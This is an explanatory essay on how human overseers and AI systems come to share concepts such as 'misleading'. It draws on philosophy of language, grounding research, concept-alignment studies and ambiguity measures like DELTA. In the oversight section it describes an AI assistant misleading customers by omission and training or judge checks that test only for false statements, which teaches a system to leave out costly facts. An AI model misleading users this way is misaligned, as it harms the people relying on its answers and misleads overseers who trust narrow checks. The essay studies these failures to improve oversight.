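# Building and checking shared concepts between human overseers and AI systems

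## What it means for a person and a model to share a concept

People direct AI systems mostly in ordinary language. An overseer, meaning someone who instructs a language model or judges its work, relies on words such as "harmful", "misleading" or "finished", and has to hope that the model applies them to the same cases. When it does not, the mismatch can last a long time because both keep using the same word. Researchers who study how to build and check shared concepts try to prevent such mismatches, or at least detect them. They draw on the psychology of conversation, the philosophy of language, legal theory and the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Some of this work is much older than the AI systems they now apply it to.

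Suppose an overseer asks a model to review the replies of a bank's customer assistant and flag any that would mislead the reader. One customer had asked whether he could withdraw money from a certain savings account whenever he liked. The assistant replied that he could, at any time and without notice. This was true, but the assistant left out that anyone who withdraws money in the first year loses all the interest. The model finds no false statement and so doesn't flag the reply, which the overseer considers clearly misleading. The overseer and the model are using different tests for "misleading", and nothing in the model's work would have revealed the difference before this reply came up.

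### Concept, extension and intension

A concept here is whatever someone uses to sort the cases a word applies to from those it does not. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main candidates: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about cats), and an abstract object of the kind Gottlob Frege called a sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves "concept" for the representation and uses "conceptions" for the information a thinker uses to categorise things. An overseer can leave most of this open, because she cares about how the cases are sorted and why.

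The extension of a concept is the set of cases it applies to, which here is all the misleading answers. Its intension is the set of properties that are supposed to make a case fall under it, which here is whatever makes an answer misleading. The distinction is old, but the current terms are those of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. His account suits the overseer's position well because he asked how an outsider could find out either one. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) imagined a linguist who studies the speech of one German, Karl. The linguist asks Karl about one thing after another and sorts them into those he calls "Hund", those he says are not "Hund", and those he will not commit himself about. The size of the last group measures how vague the word is for Karl.

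This procedure yields an extension, at least for the region the linguist has covered. The intension is harder to determine, because different properties can pick out exactly the same things. If one linguist writes that "Pferd" means horse and another writes that it means horse or unicorn, no actual animal can be used to test which is right, because there are no unicorns. Carnap proposed asking about possible cases. The linguist could describe to Karl a horse with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, or show him a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd".

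The savings answer, like the unicorn, is a case that distinguishes two concepts that might otherwise look the same. Suppose the misleading answers in the first thousand replies were exactly the ones that contained a false statement. "Contains a false statement" and "would leave the reader with a false belief that matters to his decision" would then apply to the same replies, and even perfect agreement between the overseer and the model would not show which of the two the model was using. The overseer can write a case that distinguishes them instead of waiting for one to come up.

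Carnap was arguing against W. V. O. Quine, who held that the choice between intensions that fit the same extension is not a question of fact. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which argues that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values, retells Quine's later and better-known example. A speaker of an unknown language points towards a rabbit in the grass and says "gavagai", which might mean a rabbit, a stage in the life of a rabbit, or an undetached part of one. Invented cases don't help much in choosing between these meanings, because wherever one of these things is present, so are the others. This is less of a problem for oversight than it may seem, because a difference that no case could reveal will never change which answers a model flags. Problems arise in practice when some case would reveal a difference but nobody has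 tried it.

The overseer's own concept may have gaps too. Carnap expected Karl to have little difficulty applying "Mensch" (human being) to animals now alive, but great difficulty with creatures halfway between man and lion, which he had never needed to classify. To that extent, Carnap thought, Karl does not completely understand his own word. Similarly, an overseer who has never considered answers that omit a very unlikely risk has no settled judgment about them for a model to match.

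### Verdicts, reasons and representations

"Sharing a concept" can mean at least three things. The overseer and the model may flag the same answers as misleading. The same properties of an answer may lead both to flag it. Or their internal representations of misleading answers may be similar.

Any of these can hold without the others. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its verdicts match a person's as long as the wolves stand in snow, but a wolf on grass would presumably reveal the difference. The definition a model gives can also differ from what governs its verdicts. A model might define "misleading" just as the overseer would, including omissions, and still pass the savings answer.

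Similar internal representations are limited evidence that a person and a model share a concept. Researchers often compare two systems by checking whether items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Rane and colleagues regard such correspondences as clues, but warn that they do not guarantee that a model uses a concept the way people do. Different internal representations do not prove that the concepts differ, either. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke maintains that the same concept can have different mental representations in different people. If he is right, there is no reason to require a model's representation of a concept to match a person's.

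Carnap described two ways to determine a speaker's intension. He compared them to two ways of finding out whether a car can reach a certain acceleration, which are to drive it or to study the motor and calculate. With Karl, a human speaker, only the first method was practical. So Carnap imagined a language-using robot with a detailed blueprint, from which an investigator could calculate how it would apply a word to any object, including unicorns. Carnap thought this method was more powerful because it could give a general answer, whereas questioning covers one case at a time. Language models are close to this robot, but they lack the blueprint. Their developers can look up every number in the network, but those numbers come from training, and as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a large trained network contains no explicit rules that anyone could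 read off.

The available checks therefore test different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Counting how often a model and a person agree on a set of cases tests verdicts. Asking the model to define a word or defend a verdict tests the reasons it states, while invented cases that change one property at a time test the reasons its verdicts depend on. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's internal activity, test representations.

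### Grounding

Sharing a concept does not require a perfect match. Rane and colleagues observe that one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and the two can still talk about apples without trouble. Before chatbots existed, psychologists of language had studied in detail how people establish that they have understood each other well enough.

Clark and Schaefer (1989) began *Contributing to Discourse* with an assumption they found in most theories of conversation, that when a speaker utters the right sentence at the right time, its content joins the common ground, meaning what both parties take for granted and know that they both take for granted. In their example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think that Ann means Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. The last misunderstanding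 is the closest to the trouble over "mislead", since Bob has heard every word correctly and has the right woman in mind.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe two phases in adding something to the common ground. In the presentation phase, one party puts forward an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Both can stop when they reach the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the partner has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan call the joint effort to reach this criterion grounding. They stress that people look for positive evidence of understanding and are not content with the absence of complaints. As the bank example shows, a partner who has misread an instruction without noticing has no complaint to make.

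Clark and Schaefer ranked five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest, with word-for-word repetition as the strongest. Traum objected, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, that demonstrating what one has understood is usually better evidence than repetition, which may show only that one has heard. The scale below includes his correction and takes the overseer's instruction as the thing to be understood.

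1. Continued attention: the model goes on accepting replies to check. Face to face, a steady gaze does this job; in a text window hardly anything does.
2. A relevant next turn: the model returns its first batch of flags.
3. Acknowledgement: the model replies "Understood."
4. Restatement: the model replies that it will flag any answer that would mislead its reader.
5. Demonstration: the model flags the savings answer and explains that the customer would expect to withdraw his money without losing anything.

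Traum's correction matters more for a language model than for a person. Clark and Schaefer distinguished four states a listener can be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. Repetition is good evidence of the third. This makes it very useful in calls to directory enquiries, and in the British calls that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. But a model that receives an instruction as text already has the words, and can repeat them regardless of how it then uses them. Paraphrase, which Clark and Schaefer count as a form of demonstration, is only slightly better evidence if the model replaces one disputed word with another, for example by offering to flag anything "deceptive".

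Traum pointed out that a relevant next turn can be mere obliviousness, when the partner carries on exactly as he would have if the speaker had said nothing. The first batch of flags may be such a case, since a model told to look for false statements might have returned the same batch. But a next turn can also quickly reveal a misreading. In one recorded conversation that Clark and Schaefer analysed, a man asked who "evaluates" a property, and his partner answered that the building society's surveyor did. He had meant to ask who sets the asking price, and her answer showed him at once that she had taken the word differently. An overseer can catch misreadings this way only if she looks at the answers the model passed as well as the ones it flagged.

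The evidence needed to show that a person and a model share a concept depends on the purpose, and the two may disagree about how much is enough. Clark and Brennan describe a father who teaches his five-year-old son a game and keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy thinks it necessary. An overseer is usually in the father's position. If she wants help with a dozen draft replies that she will read herself, two or three trial cases may be enough. But if the model's flags will determine which replies reach a million customers, she needs many more demonstrations, including difficult ones.

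The medium also affects how easily a person and a model can get evidence that they understand each other. In a typed exchange, the turns come in order and the text stays on the screen, but there are no facial expressions to show confusion. With a standing instruction, which the overseer writes once and a program then attaches to every request, the overseer gets no reply that would show how the model understood it.

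"Mutual belief" may not describe anything that holds between a person and a model. Even between people it is an idealisation; Traum cites a proof that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over an unreliable channel. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that when a model converges with a partner on a way of describing something (a conceptual pact, if the two settle on it), it may only be repeating earlier wording, with no common ground behind it. They therefore built a joint puzzle that a person and a model can complete only by coordinating their actions. That is a good reason to put most weight on the last line of the list above, since the overseer can see whether the model flags the savings answer, whatever the model believes.

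Grounding in this sense differs from symbol grounding, which concerns how words connect to the world at all. Stevan Harnad posed that problem in 1990 by describing a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every string of characters leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models, which compute with vectors of numbers, face a version of the same problem, and they separate five senses of "grounding" that writers often confuse. Clark's sense is the one they call communicative, which Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes as the coordination of understanding between interlocutors. Whether a model's words refer to anything remains in dispute. Some philosophers hold that they inherit reference from human texts, much as people today can refer to Napoleon without having met him, and Rhee allows models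 a derivative form of reference. Resolving this dispute would not settle the case of the savings answer, because the two people who disagreed about "evaluates" were both using words that were already connected to the world.

### Where the problem enters oversight

The worst misunderstandings are those that neither party recognises. Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that AI systems are making them more likely and harder to notice. In ordinary conversation, somebody stops to clear up a difficulty about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian imagines a chain in which a head of state's AI assistant turns a vague request into a letter, a ministry's assistant interprets the letter as an order, and a minister mistakes the brisk tone of the summary for urgency. Nobody in the chain has occasion to ask what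 the head of state meant. The oversight of AI systems has a similar structure, and the meaning of a word like "mislead" can change at several points along the way.

An overseer may tell a model not to "mislead", and the model may check only for false statements without the difference ever coming up. The same word may also appear in the rules that developers use for training. Human raters or other models score a system's answers against these rules, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. If the scorers look only for false statements, the system learns that it can leave out important information as long as what it says is true, although nobody decided to allow this.

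Developers also use judge models, language models that decide whether an output meets a written rule, because people cannot read every output. A judge that applies the narrow test will approve the savings answer, and so will the model it is judging if that model checks its own work by the same test. People can easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. Finally, suppose the judge finds that 1% of the assistant's answers are misleading, and an evaluator at the bank reads this result. The evaluator, who understands "misleading" as the overseer does, will conclude that the other 99% left customers properly informed, although the judge has established only that it found nothing false in them.

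## Choosing whose concept counts and how close the match must be

A model may learn an overseer's standards from what she does as well as from what she tells it. Suppose a model learns what the overseer at the bank objects to from which old replies she approves and which she rejects. She approves the savings answer because she has never heard of the rule about lost interest. If the model assumes that she knows the terms of the account, it will infer that she does not mind when the assistant leaves out an expensive condition. It will then approve similar replies, and every approval she gives in ignorance will strengthen the inference.

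### Inferring values from behaviour

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) formally analyzed this kind of mistake in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's actions and infers which rewards would make those actions sensible. Such inferences are useful because they carry over to new situations. For example, a program that has seen someone avoid spinach at home can predict what she will avoid in a restaurant, but if it inferred the wrong rewards, that mistake carries over too.

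Their main example is Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She would much rather get it at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through one of the surrounding buildings. Some of these buildings are unlocked, but Alice does not know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

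In the standard method, the observer weighs each candidate set of rewards R against the recorded path ζ by Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

The term P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with rewards R would take this path. To calculate it, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, assuming a planner who knows the true layout and acts almost optimally. Rane and colleagues drop the assumption about the layout. People have limited attention and often plan with a simplified picture of their situation, called a construal. The observer should therefore infer the rewards and the construal, T′, together:

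P(R, T′ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T′) · P(R, T′)

Alice's trip to the fast-food restaurant now has two possible explanations. She may prefer the restaurant, or she may think she cannot get to the bakery.

The researchers tested both methods on simulated walkers in three small mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks in the way, some with pale notches that a walker could pass through. In the hardest condition, the walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid. It could reach the pink goal without using a notch in only one maze, so it went to pink once and to yellow twice. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow and had gone to pink by mistake. The joint method gave the right answer, because a walker that prefers pink and overlooks the notches would take exactly these three paths. When the walker used the notches, both methods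 did equally well.

The paper also gives a limit on how much the standard method can lose. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a planner gives to each step relative to the one before it. Let M be the largest reward, and D the largest difference between what an action really leads to and what the person thinks it leads to. Measured by the rewards collected in the real task, a learner that ignores construals and one that models them can differ by at most:

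γ · M · D / (1 − γ)²

This is an upper bound on the damage and does not show that any occurs. In mazes like these, it is also too high to be informative. A walker who mistakes a notch for a wall expects to stay where she is if she steps into it, when in fact she would move, and that error alone brings D to its maximum of 2. If γ is 0.9, the bound is 180 times M, although the total difference between any two ways of acting cannot exceed 20 times M. The case for modelling construals therefore rests mainly on the simulations, which show that the mistake does happen, at least in mazes designed to produce it.

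People can make the joint inference too. The researchers showed the same paths to 100 participants and asked whether each walker had realised that she could go through notches, and whether she preferred pink. On the preference question, 98% or 99% were right in each of the three easier conditions and 70% in the hardest. The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation rests on only four data points. The researchers had told participants beforehand that notches can be hard to see, and that a walker always picks her preferred colour if she thinks she can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for a walker overlooking a notch once someone has mentioned the possibility, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

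One could object that Alice lacks a fact rather than a concept, since she surely knows what an unlocked building is. The difference matters to an overseer because the remedies differ. If she approved the savings answer because she didn't know about the interest rule, telling her the rule will change her verdict. But more facts about the account won't change it if she already knew the rule and approved the answer because she takes "misleading" to mean "false".

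### Coordination without agreement

The case that Rane and colleagues make for aligning concepts before values has roughly four steps:

1. What a person values depends on the concepts she uses to understand her situation.
2. A system that learns her values from her behaviour has to make some assumption about those concepts.
3. If the assumption is wrong, the system can be confidently wrong about her values.
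4. The system must therefore align its concepts with hers in order to align its values with hers.

In *Concept Alignment*, their paper from the following year, Rane and colleagues illustrate the first step with young children, who believe a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child who both want equal shares of juice may still find it hard to agree on how to divide it.

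The first three steps are plausible, but they do not fully support the fourth. The adult can learn that the child wants an equal share if she knows that the child judges quantity by height. She does not have to judge it that way herself. Similarly, the joint method keeps its own correct map of the maze, including the notches, and adds a hypothesis about the walker's map. The argument supports the claim that a system needs an accurate model of the person's concepts, but the system could have that model without using those concepts itself. It also does not have to get the concepts right before it infers values, since the joint method infers both at the same time from the same paths.

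Some linguists doubt that even two people need similar concepts to communicate. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) challenge the common assumption that members of a community understand each other because they have grown up with similar concepts. They adapt an example from the psychologists Connell and Lynott. One person has only met dogs small enough to fit in a handbag, and another has only met large working dogs. The two can chat about liking dogs and having just got one from the shelter, although each is picturing a very different animal. Kabbach and Herbelot call such concepts compatible because they differ but nothing in the conversation brings them into conflict.

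Kabbach and Herbelot explored how far this goes by simulating speakers with word-vector models, which represent each word by numbers derived from the words that occur near it. They built the models from different collections of text to represent speakers with different backgrounds. They split each model into components, ordered from general patterns of the language to peculiarities of the collection, and measured how well they could fit one model's components onto another's. The general components fitted well because they were alike. Further down the order the fit got worse, but then improved again among components that had almost nothing in common. Kabbach and Herbelot concluded that what is unique to each speaker can help speakers coordinate. However, the effect almost disappeared when they first removed the words that occurred in only one of the two collections. They concede that it could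 be an artefact of the method, though they suspect that human minds work similarly. No people took part, and a good fit between two sets of vectors is very different from a successful conversation, so the dog example is probably the better evidence.

The conversation about dogs succeeds because it doesn't depend on their size. If one speaker offered to look after the other's dog in a small flat, they would soon notice the difference. Kabbach and Herbelot mention research on how people matched words to the functions of a computer, where words had to produce actions. Agreement on which word to use for a function was only 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and interfaces that relied on such words were practically unusable.

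Oversight is more like the computer commands than the chat about dogs, because the model has to sort every reply, and any reply it sorts differently from the overseer is a conflict, whether or not anyone notices. But the linguists' argument reduces what the overseer has to check. As with the grounding criterion in conversation, the match only has to be good enough for the purpose, so she and the model can differ over cases that will never arise or would not change what anyone does.

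### Variation among people

So far the target has been the overseer's own concept. Other people may not share it, and she is likely to overestimate how many do. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each participant was asked about either ten animals or ten American politicians, and answered every question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing, but two different people gave the same answer only 50% of the time.

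Marti and colleagues estimated how many concepts lay behind these answers with a statistical method that sorts people into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. The method keeps the number of groups low, but adds another when people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. With about a hundred people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They then applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from a sample. The estimates ran from about 5 to 50 concepts per word, which they summarise as at least ten to thirty variants even for common nouns. They got similar results in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged, for example, whether a finch is smart or a seal is graceful.

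In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They tended to guess about two-thirds, almost regardless of the true figure. Even people who gave very rare answers usually thought most others would agree. An overseer who feels sure that everyone understands "misleading" as she does may be making the same mistake.

These experiments show variation in what people associate with a word, but they do not show that people disagree about which birds are finches. Two people could sort every bird the same way and still differ on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, a question few people are likely to have considered before. Differences in association would affect sorting only in some cases, likely the unusual ones where people have no settled practice to follow.

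Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, come closer to the overseer's problem because they compared people's definitions with their choices. They asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, such as "plant", "jacket" and "chess", in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model turned each definition into a vector so that definitions with similar meanings lay close together. The researchers measured the distance between two definitions as (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

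They used these distances to calculate two quantities for each concept. Sharedness is 1 minus the expected distance between two people picked at random. It was lowest for "plant", at 0.787, and highest for "jacket", at 0.847. Idiosyncrasy is the share of the variation in distances that comes from some people being consistently further from everyone else. If τ² is the variance that each person contributes and σ² is the variance left over, idiosyncrasy equals 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²), where the 2 reflects the two people in each pair. It ranged from 0.646 for "game" to 0.725 for "jacket". "Jacket" could come top on both measures because people's definitions of it were alike on average, and much of the remaining difference came from particular people. But a person with an unusual way of writing could look the same as one with an unusual concept, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot be sure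 what drives the differences between vectors.

Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether a person's definition of a word predicts how they apply it. Participants saw pairs of descriptions and chose the one that better matched their own understanding of the word. For "plant", one pair was a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition, and were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for guessing. Participants who answered the same question twice gave the same answer 89.3% of the time, which sets a rough ceiling for any prediction. When the researchers used another participant's definition instead, they were right 60.6% of the time. The definitions therefore carried some information about people's choices, but very little of it was specific to the person who wrote them.

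A careful reader might have predicted more than this automatic comparison did, and choosing the more typical plant is a different task from deciding whether something is a plant. Even so, the gap between 63.0% and 89.3% suggests that one sentence may not be enough for an overseer to convey her concept. Her definition of "misleading" may not determine many of her own verdicts, and a colleague's definition might predict them almost as well.

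### An expert, a majority or a spread

If people's concepts differ, somebody has to decide whose concept a model should follow. Often nobody does, and the model settles the matter by default. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model silently picks one of a word's several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally settle the question or agree to leave it open. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case under this rule, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that. A manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant may also get a name without learning which meaning of "qualified" produced it.

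People settle ambiguous words all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to do so too. They are particularly concerned about models for three reasons: one model's reading can affect an enormous number of decisions, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for contesting it. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often models settle on one reading of a contested word or how much harm this does. They add that agreement among several models would not remove the problem, because if every model reads a contested word the same way, people may not realise that there was a choice to make.

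There is some evidence that models offer a narrower range of concepts than people do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu's *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) tested ten small open models on similarity questions like those of Marti and colleagues, and asked them which colours they associated with various words. To simulate a population, the researchers gave each model many different personas or increased the randomness of its output. No model came close to human diversity. Models trained on human or AI preferences, a common way of making them safer and more helpful, were generally less diverse than comparable models without this training. All ten models are now long out of date.

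In a second paper, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) tested a later model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 25 sensitive concepts. He asked it 20 times for the first three words that came to mind for each concept and compared its answers with those of human participants. The human answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. This comparison is not quite fair, because 20 runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people. For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer on average to a person's answers than two people's answers were to each other. A point near the middle of a group would show the same pattern, so the model may have been giving something like an average human answer.

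For many words, an average is not the best target. When a word has a technical or legal use, an expert's concept is the strongest candidate. Experts can explain their judgments and be held accountable for them, and they have usually thought about cases that other people have never met. The bank's compliance officer, for instance, knows which account conditions matter. But experts also disagree. Durstewitz and Buehler cite 2009 work by Levitis and colleagues, who found that behavioural biologists do not agree on what counts as behaviour.

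Expert knowledge can also be the wrong kind for the purpose. Marti and colleagues recall that in 1893 the US Supreme Court classed the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law was supposed to follow the word's ordinary meaning, not its botanical one. Similarly, the compliance officer knows the terms of the savings account too well to be misled by the assistant's answer, so she may find it hard to imagine a customer who would be.

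That is a reason to consult the customers, and perhaps to adopt the majority's concept. They read the replies and bear the consequences, and whether a reply is misleading depends partly on what they come to believe. But there may be no majority concept. Marti and colleagues estimated that two people picked at random would share a concept of a given politician only 13% to 33% of the time. If more than half the population shared one concept, the figure would be above 25%, so no concept has a majority for the politicians at the lower end of this range.

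The overseer could let people vote on each reply instead, but the results may not match anyone's concept. Suppose three customers judge three replies. Anna objects to the first and second, Ben to the second and third, and Carla to the first and third. Two customers object to each reply, so a majority vote rejects all three, although each customer finds one of them acceptable.

The remaining option is to record what share of people would call each reply misleading. A vote discards this information. A reply that misleads one customer in ten would easily pass a vote, but it would mislead 5,000 people if the bank sent it to 50,000. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related method for moderating online content, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. A model's sensitivity to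 wording may be an easy way to spot borderline cases, though it is not the same as disagreement among people.

Keeping the spread requires many judgments of each reply, and the overseer has to repeat some of them to separate real differences in meaning from carelessness. The bank must still decide whether to send the reply, so somebody has to decide what share of misled customers is too high. In practice, the overseer might combine all these sources. The compliance officer could decide which conditions matter, a sample of customers could show how many readers miss them, and the overseer could set the acceptable share and take responsibility for it.

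### Setting error rates

Once the overseer knows whose concept counts, she can decide how closely the model must match it. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues propose that communicating with an AI system in ordinary language should be functionally equivalent to communicating with a person. They add that the standard of proof should be higher than it is between people, because people can take more for granted about each other. An overseer may also need a closer match than two people normally achieve, since people's concepts often differ without their realising it.

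Raw agreement, the share of cases on which the model and the overseer give the same verdict, is a poor measure when the thing she is looking for is rare. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 answers and 1,000 of them (1%) are misleading by the standard she has chosen. A model that flags nothing agrees with her about the other 99,000, so its raw agreement is 99%.

Suppose that 600 of the misleading answers contain a false statement and the other 400 mislead by omission. A narrow model flags only those 600. A broad model also looks for omissions. It catches 900 of the 1,000 misleading answers but wrongly flags 2,000 sound ones. The table includes kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

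| Model | Misleading answers caught (of 1,000) | Sound answers flagged (of 99,000) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Narrow | 600 | 0 | 99.6% | 0.75 |
| Broad | 900 | 2,000 | 97.9% | 0.45 |

The broad model has the lowest raw agreement of the three, lower even than the model that does nothing. Kappa shows that the idle model is useless, but it still ranks the narrow model well above the broad one. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that passing a misleading answer does far more harm than flagging a sound one.

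The overseer should therefore set separate limits for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The miss rate is the share of misleading answers that the model passes, which is 100% for the idle model, 40% for the narrow one and 10% for the broad one. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the model flags. It is only about 2% for the broad model, but sound answers are so common that this still creates a lot of work. Only 900 of the broad model's 2,900 flags, or 31%, are correct.

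How she should balance the two depends on the cost of checking a flagged answer and the harm done by a missed one. Suppose each check costs £2 in staff time. The broad model produces 2,300 more flags than the narrow one, which cost £4,600 to check, and it prevents 300 misses. It is worth the extra money if a missed answer does more than about £15 of harm. The bank should therefore use the broad model if a misled customer typically loses £40 in interest, but the narrow one if the only consequence is a second phone call that costs £5.

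The same reasoning applies to individual answers if the model can estimate how likely each one is to be misleading. An answer deserves a check when this probability, multiplied by the harm a misleading answer would do, exceeds the cost of checking. If a check costs £2, the model should flag answers that are more than 5% likely to be misleading when £40 is at stake, and more than 40% likely when £5 is at stake. A standard reply that goes to thousands of customers could do so much harm that even a tiny probability justifies a check.

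An overall miss rate can also hide a difference in concepts. The narrow model misses 40% of misleading answers, including every one that misleads by omission. A model that shared the overseer's concept but applied it inconsistently would miss some answers that mislead by omission and some that mislead in other ways. The overseer should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each kind of case she cares about, and set the strictest limits where a miss would do the most harm.

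Miss rates are hard to measure when misleading answers are rare. If 1% of answers are misleading, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1% of misleading answers, the overseer would need to see it catch about 300 of them without a miss, because a model that misses exactly 1% would do this only about one time in twenty. She would have to read about 30,000 randomly sampled answers to find that many. She can collect or write misleading answers instead, but then she will test the model only on the kinds she has thought of.

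Her own mistakes also matter. If she wrongly labels 1% of the sound answers as misleading, she adds 990 false cases to the 1,000 real ones. A model that applied her concept perfectly would then appear to miss about half of the answers she labeled misleading. Before she sets a target for the model, she should judge a sample of answers twice and see how often she agrees with herself.

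## Measuring how far a written rule settles its cases

An overseer who knows her own concept well may still word it in a way that leaves many cases open. "Do not mislead the reader" seems clear but is hard to apply to the savings answer. To measure how much a rule leaves open, researchers usually collect difficult cases, ask several readers (people or models) to apply the rule to each case separately, and measure how much their verdicts differ.

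### The DELTA score

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) turned this procedure into a score called DELTA in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They define a rule's ambiguity as the expected disagreement among the people it concerns about how it applies to particular cases. The score does not depend on whether the wording sounds vague.

Each reader answers two yes-or-no questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? The answers should be opposite, but sometimes they aren't. The researchers give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material when the rule is that students cannot use AI for their homework. A reader may feel that the rule doesn't prohibit this but doesn't exactly permit it either.

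A reader who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" gets the value x = 1, and one who answers the other way round gets 0. A reader whose two answers don't fit together gets 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all readers, the disagreement about the case is:

d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)

The formula treats x̄ as the probability that a reader would rule the case permitted. Two verdicts drawn at random would then conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This is at most one half, so doubling it gives d a scale from 0 to 1. The rule's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

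Suppose five readers apply "do not mislead" to three of the bank assistant's replies:

| Reply | Readers who think the rule permits it | x̄ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The savings answer | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| "Transfers usually arrive the same day", when a third take longer | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| A false interest rate | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

The average, and so the DELTA score, is 0.53.

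Disagreement about a case can come from readers who cannot make up their minds or from readers who have made them up differently. The score splits exactly into these two parts. With n readers, and s² as the variance of their x values:

d = (4/n) · Σ x(1 − x) + 4s²

The first term is zero in the table because every reader gave a firm verdict. Suppose instead that one reader thinks the rule permits the savings answer, two think the rule prohibits it, and two each contradict themselves. The average is still 0.4 and the disagreement is still 0.96, but now 0.40 of the disagreement comes from the readers' own indecision and 0.56 from differences between them.

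Because of the first term, a rule can get the maximum score of 1 on a case it has nothing to do with, since every reader may say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits it. A few rude but accurate replies could therefore make "do not mislead" look highly ambiguous. Easy cases lower the score. If the overseer added 97 replies with obvious falsehoods to the three above, and all five readers objected to each, the score would fall from 0.53 to 0.016. For these reasons, Dong and colleagues use the scores only to compare rules that the same kind of readers have applied to the same cases. A low score also doesn't show that a rule is good. "Do not state anything false" would probably score lower than "do not mislead", but it permits the savings answer.

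To test the measure with people, the researchers wrote 20 university rules about speech, ranging from a version of the legal test for incitement to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real controversies, such as one over a professor who hung a pro-police flag on his office door. Thirty Americans judged each rule, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The researchers told them to apply the rule as a referee would and to set aside their own views of the speech.

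Human readers are expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models write the cases and stand in for the readers. One model receives two versions of a rule and writes cases that comply with the first but break the second. Given "do not state anything false" and "do not mislead", it should produce something like the savings answer. The same model also invents readers with opposed interests, such as an administrator and a student activist, and a second model answers as each of them.

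On the campus rules, the ranking from simulated readers had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from real readers, where 1 would mean the same order. This is a moderate result from one subject area and 20 rules, and it tests only the simulated readers, because the cases were the real controversies. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each rule was, or asking it to imagine how much people would disagree, did clearly worse, with only a weak correlation in both cases.

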